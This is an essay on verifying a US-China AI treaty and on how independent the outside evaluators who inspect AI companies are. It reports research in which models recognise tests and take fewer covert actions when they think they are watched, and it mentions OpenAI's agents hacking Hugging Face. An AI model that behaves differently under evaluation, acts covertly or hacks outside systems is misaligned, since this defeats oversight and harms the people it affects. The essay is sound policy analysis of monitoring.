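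The sensor layer works much like nuclear accountancy. Inspectors estimate how much computing a data centre did in total and subtract what its owner declared. It also has the same weakness at large plants. Take 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their maximum:

100,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

If inspectors can measure this to within 1%, their uncertainty is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the draft's upper limit. The calculation used earlier for plutonium implies that they would have to cut that uncertainty to about 0.1% to reliably detect an extra run of 10^24 FLOP. The 1% is again a round number for illustration, but the example shows why sensors would need support from other layers.

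Baker and colleagues say each complete layer could verify compliance by itself, and the six are largely independent. If each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all six together would miss fewer than 2% of violations, while the three human layers alone would miss 12.5%. But the human layers may be less independent than this assumes, because a state that kept its project to a few loyal people would weaken all three at once.

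Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A thousand H100s could complete a run at the draft's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, so even the largest run below that limit is near or below the small end of that range. As g reduces the compute that a dangerous model needs, a secret project also needs fewer chips, less electricity and fewer staff, which weakens both the sensors and the human layers. Chip features would stay effective longest, provided that manufacturers built them into every chip.

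### Tests that models outgrow

Governments could regulate what a model can do instead of how much compute went into it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test whether a new model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. This kind of test doesn't depend on g, but it can become outdated in other ways.

Many tests of general ability have become outdated quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, appeared in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and the test's owner, Epoch AI, declared it saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

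METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. It expanded its set of tasks in January 2026, in *Time Horizon 1.1*. By May it was warning, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that the set could not give reliable results above 16 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that level.

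| Test | Introduced | Ceiling or retirement | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | September 2026 | 14 months |
| METR's expanded tasks | January 2026 | May 2026 | A little over 3 months |

SWE-bench Verified failed for different reasons. OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of its problems and that the tests for many of the hardest problems rejected correct answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

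A test that has reached its ceiling can still be useful to a treaty. If the treaty forbids models that can do a particular task, passing the test is a warning even when every new model passes. The ceiling is a problem when the danger comes from abilities beyond those the test measures, or when governments want to know how fast models are approaching a limit.

A model that behaves differently during a test is a bigger problem, because inspectors may record a false pass. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

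Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found evidence that a model's recognising a test can change the result. Models were less likely to take covert actions when they believed that someone was testing them. These experiments used models from 2025, and later ones may be better at spotting tests. Inspectors could make tests more realistic or examine a model's internal workings. But Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nobody can yet read those workings well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

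A treaty could leave tests out of its main text and let a technical body replace them as they become outdated, much as the OPCW can update its list of chemicals. Even that would probably be too slow, since the OPCW's fast procedure takes about a year if nobody objects, and METR's tasks reached their limit in a little over three months. The body would need authority to change tests without asking governments each time, and a stock of unpublished tests ready to use.

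### What closer monitoring gives away

Closer monitoring is an obvious response to this decay, but Daley warns that it may also expose strategic secrets. For example, the United States and China might each want to know what the other's largest training runs produced, but the records that would show this could also reveal how to build the models.

The six layers support his argument. A network tap sits on the data a rival would most like to steal, and an interview that exposes cheating well could also expose a promising line of research. Bessent said in November that American companies had to keep their technological lead, so Washington would presumably consider such losses serious. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the fall in g's favour raises the amount of access verification requires, while the amount each government can safely give stays about the same. If governments can only just give the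 required access safely at signature, they may be unable to do so a few years later.

Daley's argument is weaker if the parties can verify compliance without revealing secrets. The INF Treaty's missile-plant sensor made this possible. Daley's cryptographic chips might do the same for AI, and Baker and colleagues propose analysing sensitive data on small computer clusters that both sides can physically guard. But these methods belong to the layers that need the most research. Until they work, governments will have to decide how much secrecy to give up for greater certainty about compliance, as they did in the 1963 test-ban talks.

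### Doubts that a treaty is possible

Some people experienced in security policy and arms control doubt that governments will get far enough to face these problems. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow, VOA reported. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a freeze. Trump has said he opposes "globalist regulation" of AI.

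Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, want arms control for military AI but concede that it may be too early. They note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check, and that AI has no equivalent way to detect harm in advance. Private companies lead AI development, and the technology may have changed by the time negotiators finish. They are more hopeful about confidence-building measures, in which countries share information without agreeing to limits.

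Their point about measurement is only partly right. Inspectors can measure chips and electricity because both are physical, but they can't measure well how dangerous the resulting model is. Satellites had a similar limitation, since they could count missile launchers but not warheads.

The political objection is stronger today than the technical one, but it could also change faster. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. Baker and colleagues respond to this kind of doubt by noting that governments cooperated fairly quickly after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks. Public opinion may also matter. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 poll in which 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast, although this is a much weaker position than supporting foreign inspectors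 in American data centres.

Technical work can start without a treaty. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate. Seismologists improved their methods without a complete test ban, and AI researchers could do the same now through pilot projects at willing companies. At the rates above, though, they may have only a few years before the models they want to find no longer need large clusters of chips.

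## Who inspects AI companies, and how independent they are, 2023 to 2026

Several American companies already let outside evaluators test their AI models, read internal records and interview staff, in voluntary pilot projects for one part of verification. These evaluators are the closest thing to AI inspectors today, and a treaty would probably recruit some of them and copy their methods. But they work under contracts with the companies they assess, and no treaty gives them a right to enter those companies.

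### From voluntary tests to embedded evaluators

In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that outside experts would help test their models before release. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading companies pledged to support outside evaluations, according to Tech Policy Press's *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*. These promises left each company to decide whom to invite and what to show them. In October 2024, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as quoted in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024).

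Access improved in early 2026, when METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. METR says the companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. It also says that its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) notes any other removals that were important to the report's conclusions.

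That summer, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigate. The two nonprofits had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work inside an AI company with continuing access to its models and staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee-like access". Later that month, executives of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if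 an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary and doesn't specify how the reviews should work, so a company could apparently keep this pledge while choosing and paying its own auditor and giving it very little information.

California went further in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a register of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The state had not yet decided whether the most advanced companies should have to admit embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company. Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on that by November, and on whether the state should define an adequate audit.

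A legal duty to commission an audit may achieve little if its scope is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law on AI hiring tools, which required audits but apparently did little to change employers' behaviour. Matt O'Shaughnessy, one of its writers, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law.

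### What OpenAI's assessors can see

On 16 November OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will make two assessments, of alignment (whether models do what people intend) and of monitoring, during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by trial and error.
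- Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

The assessors can see unreleased models, source code and training data if their task requires it. Apollo Research has six people there for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on site.

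This is much more access than outside testers had in 2023, but less than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to staff and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

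Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that and explain how it limits the conclusions. The blogger thezvi quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and seems right to conclude that the partners are credible but the access falls short of Altman's promise.

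### Who controls what evaluators publish

In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators published. Two people familiar with the talks said that as of 5 October, weeks after promising evaluators editorial independence, both companies still wanted strict editorial control. By 8 October, one source said, Anthropic's position towards some evaluators appeared to have changed.

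Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports, that it redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

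The sources are anonymous, and the talks were still under way when they spoke. But Anthropic's reply confirms part of the story, since a right to approve reports by new evaluators is editorial control. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in business, but they matter more here because information showing how dangerous a model is may also show how to build it.

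For its November report on Anthropic, METR spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data and interviewing staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic then redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, as METR acknowledges in a passage in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

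Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about (post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This is a reasonable defence of some secrecy, but the redactions still leave outsiders unable to check the finding, just as they could not check the American evidence on Russia's 9M729 missile.

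### The price of being invited back

Evaluators can have a reason to soften a report even if no company asks them to. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on both auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

This pressure affects evaluators who care only about the public. Suppose a frank report is worth 10 to the public and a softened one 7. The evaluator expects to do five more assessments, each worth at least 7. Frankness gains 3 now but puts 35 at risk, so softening looks better if the chance that frankness ends the evaluator's access is above

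3 ÷ 35 ≈ 9%

(The numbers are invented. The sum also flatters softening, because readers who suspect it will trust every later report less.)

METR and Redwood have admitted to something close to this. They edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said OpenAI's changes had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting. I find this the most useful evidence on the question because it comes from the evaluators and concerns a particular report.

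However, a critical report need not end an inspector's relationship with a company, at least one that wants a reputation for openness. In May 2026 METR (2026) publicly criticised Anthropic's argument about the risks from automating AI research. It found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample and poorly designed questions. Three months later Anthropic gave METR deeper access than before.

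### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him orally, without giving details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job", and he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing any intellectual property.

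OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three researchers had described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It gave no details of the breach and said it generally keeps employment matters private. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports the statement.

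The public evidence does not show who is right. In both accounts, the stated reason for the dismissals was the handling of information, but the accounts differ on whether that was the real reason. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the next month.

The dismissals could still weaken evaluation. Evaluators learn where to look partly from employees, and employees who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs may now say less, even if OpenAI had good grounds. Clear written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would reduce the fear of talking to them. The interviews and whistleblowing that Baker and colleagues propose for a treaty would also depend on staff being willing to talk.

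### The Forum's five conditions

Evaluators have tried to set common terms. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter with five minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The table compares the conditions in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026) with what OpenAI and its assessors have announced.

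| Condition | What it involves | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | No ownership or control by AI companies, no other significant business with them, no pay that depends on findings, full editorial control | OpenAI chose the assessors and has rules on conflicts and cooling-off periods |
| Different viewpoints | Several organisations, free to report disagreements | Four organisations, mostly with different tasks |
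| Transparency | Public methods, access terms and findings, contact with company boards, only narrow and time-limited redactions | Apollo will publish two reports and can explain how redactions affect them |
| Protection from retaliation | Limits on lawsuits, and funding that survives an unwelcome report | Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks |
| Access | The same as highly privileged employees, with private conversations with staff | Access depends on the task, and Apollo needs OpenAI's involvement to talk to unapproved staff |

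The fourth condition is the hardest to secure by contract. After a four-month pilot, a company can decline to offer the evaluator another one, so it doesn't have to sue or make threats.

Anthropic may have trouble with the first. It has named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture and Anthropic announced a large commercial partnership in December 2025, which looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the Forum wants to exclude. Faculty's head told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical. Anthropic said in September that it was still working out the terms.

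*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper from the same month, suggests settling access rights before a review begins, so that the company can't narrow them once an evaluator finds something worrying. It also warns that an assessment loses credibility if the company has too much control over the evaluator's notes. It accepts security measures such as company-managed computers and activity logs. These may be unavoidable, but they would let a company see what its evaluators are looking at.

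### AEF-1 and its critic

The Forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, whose first version *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) dates to December 2025. Evaluators complete a checklist to show whether they meet it. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman examined its rules on independence in December 2026. As Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes or describes them, they include:

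- Section 2.2: the company under evaluation did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- Section 2.4: the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.
- Section 2.4(3): the evaluator disclosed shareholdings in it, including a competitor's.
- Section 2.4(5): the evaluator stated whether any staff on the evaluation were simultaneously working for the company or a direct competitor.

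His clearest criticism is of the word "simultaneously", which lets an evaluator who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He found that one person on METR's Anthropic assessment had been discussing a job with Anthropic, although METR's checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. A former OpenAI employee also worked on METR's earlier report covering OpenAI, and the checklist did not mention this.

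The wording Bak-Coleman quotes supports his point about the checklist, but the general duty in section 2.4 is broader. Job talks with the company under assessment are surely a potential conflict of interest, so an evaluator who hid them would break the standard. His evidence for the Anthropic case comes from disclosures in METR's report, which suggests that METR revealed the talks. The checklist still has a gap, but asking about the past four years and any current job discussions would easily close it.

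His second criticism is that section 2.2 covers control by the company under evaluation but not by its rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. A rival's influence would probably make an evaluator harsher rather than more lenient, but it would give OpenAI a good reason to withhold secrets.

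He also argues that the standard is too weak on relatives, friends and colleagues, on donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and on the prospect of future access. Future access is the most serious of these problems, and better disclosure can't fix it because every evaluator would have to declare the same interest in being invited back.

In an earlier article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes the broader charge that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, which in turn fund evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He compares this with oil companies whose investors pay for environmental inspectors. People involved in the Forum replied by directing him to AEF-1, which led to his second article. In its letter, the Forum concedes that its conditions are not comprehensive and that making embedded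 evaluators effective needs "far more work".

These connections don't show that any evaluator changed a finding, and Carpenter and Moss would want evidence of that before calling it capture. Bak-Coleman anticipates this objection, arguing that public trust matters as well as actual influence, and quotes METR's own policy, under which the test is whether full disclosure would make a reasonable outsider trust an assessment materially less. By that test, evaluators should publish their donors' interests in AI companies. Some of the movement of staff between AI companies and evaluators is explained by the small number of experts, since people who have never worked at an AI company may not know what to inspect.

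### Remedies from other fields

In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became far more honest when they were randomly assigned, paid from a central fund and checked with repeat measurements. AI evaluation has not fully adopted any of these practices.

Pooled payment has the most support. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for AI companies to finance a common assessment fund. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool the money. She cites bond issuers, who could shop around for the rating they wanted before the 2008 crisis. Anthropic has also endorsed pooling. A fund would help evaluators that depend on fees, but METR is already funded by donations and accepts no payment from companies. METR does accept access to models and free use of them. A fund could pay for these only if the companies agreed to sell them.

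Assigning evaluators at random would prevent companies from choosing their own, but there may be too few evaluators. Reuters reported that the companies have discussed barring evaluators from being embedded at one company while working at another. If that rule applied to whole organisations, five companies with four assessors each would need 20 organisations, and the Forum has 12 members. Applying it only to individuals would protect secrets nearly as well and leave far more evaluators available.

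Back-checks should be easier for AI models than for factories, because a second team can test an identical copy of the model. The results will still vary by chance. If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, an estimate from 100 runs has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so honest teams could report 3% and 7%. With 2,500 runs, the error falls to about 0.4 points. OpenAI's four assessors mostly study different questions, so they will rarely check one another's findings. Giving two of them the same question would take little extra work and make a softened report easier to spot.

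Rotating evaluators between companies matters less for now, because pilots last only a few weeks or months. That leaves little time for evaluators to grow too close to a company's staff, a concern for regulators of nuclear plants. Evaluators are more likely to know too little about the company. But the same few organisations keep returning, and a longer programme would need to move experienced people between companies.

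Evaluators could also publish more about the conditions they work under. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that each assessment include a standard summary of how the evaluator was chosen, its conflicts of interest, its pay and its level of access. This would let readers compare evaluations but would not give anyone more access.

### State evaluators

Governments can fund evaluators so that they don't need money from the companies. Britain set up the best-known state evaluator in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. It belongs to an international network of institutes that does not include China. The network has ten members, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, and completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

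Public funding means the British institute does not depend on AI companies for money, but it tests their models by agreement and has no legal power to demand access. It therefore has the same reason as METR to worry about losing access. Its staff also answer to a government that may want AI companies to invest in the country.

Some members of the network are more independent than others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) argues that an evaluator is independent only if it can help design the tests, access the models and computers directly, and continue or publish the work without permission. It examines Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents. Kenya got access through the exercise, but the public record doesn't show how long that access would last. An institute in this position may take part in an evaluation without being able to check it.

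The European Union is closest to having real inspection powers. Its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models. Draft rules would specify that the Commission can examine a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computers it runs on, and can have every level of access that a company gives its own employees, according to Future of Life Institute (2026). An evaluator with these powers wouldn't need a company's invitation, so it would have less to lose by writing a frank report. But having the powers doesn't guarantee that the Commission would use them, as the IAEA's experience with special inspections shows.

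### What a US–China inspectorate would change

Under a treaty, inspectors would have a right of access that did not depend on a company's goodwill. The main pressure on them would come from the American and Chinese governments. UNSCOM faced similar pressure when American agencies used it to collect intelligence. Inspectors from either country would have little reason to be lenient with the other's AI companies, but they would see research that their own government and companies badly wanted.

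Recruiting inspectors would be difficult because most people who understand the largest training runs have worked for the companies that do them. The Chinese government would be unlikely to welcome an inspector who had recently left OpenAI. A cooling-off period would help, but training methods change so quickly that much of an inspector's knowledge would be out of date after 48 months. A shorter period with regular retraining would preserve more expertise but protect fewer secrets.

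If each side could veto inspectors freely, it could use this problem as a reason to reject the other's best experts. China might object to METR's staff because METR works with American and British government bodies, and the United States might object to experts from Chinese state institutes. The two sides might then agree only on inspectors who knew too little to worry either of them. A rule like the Chemical Weapons Convention's, which stops a state from removing inspectors from a team once an inspection has been announced, would reduce this risk. Specialists from third countries could fill some places if they received enough access and training to form their own judgement.

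Mixed teams would let each government check the other's work. American and Chinese inspectors could test the same copy of a model on computers that both sides controlled, then write separate reports if they disagreed. Open Skies flights similarly carried officers from both sides. A mixed team could still fail if the host controlled the evidence. Under Apollo's current terms, evaluators need OpenAI's confirmation before they can publish a finding based only on employees' statements. A similar rule in a treaty would let a cheating government block its own whistleblowers' testimony.
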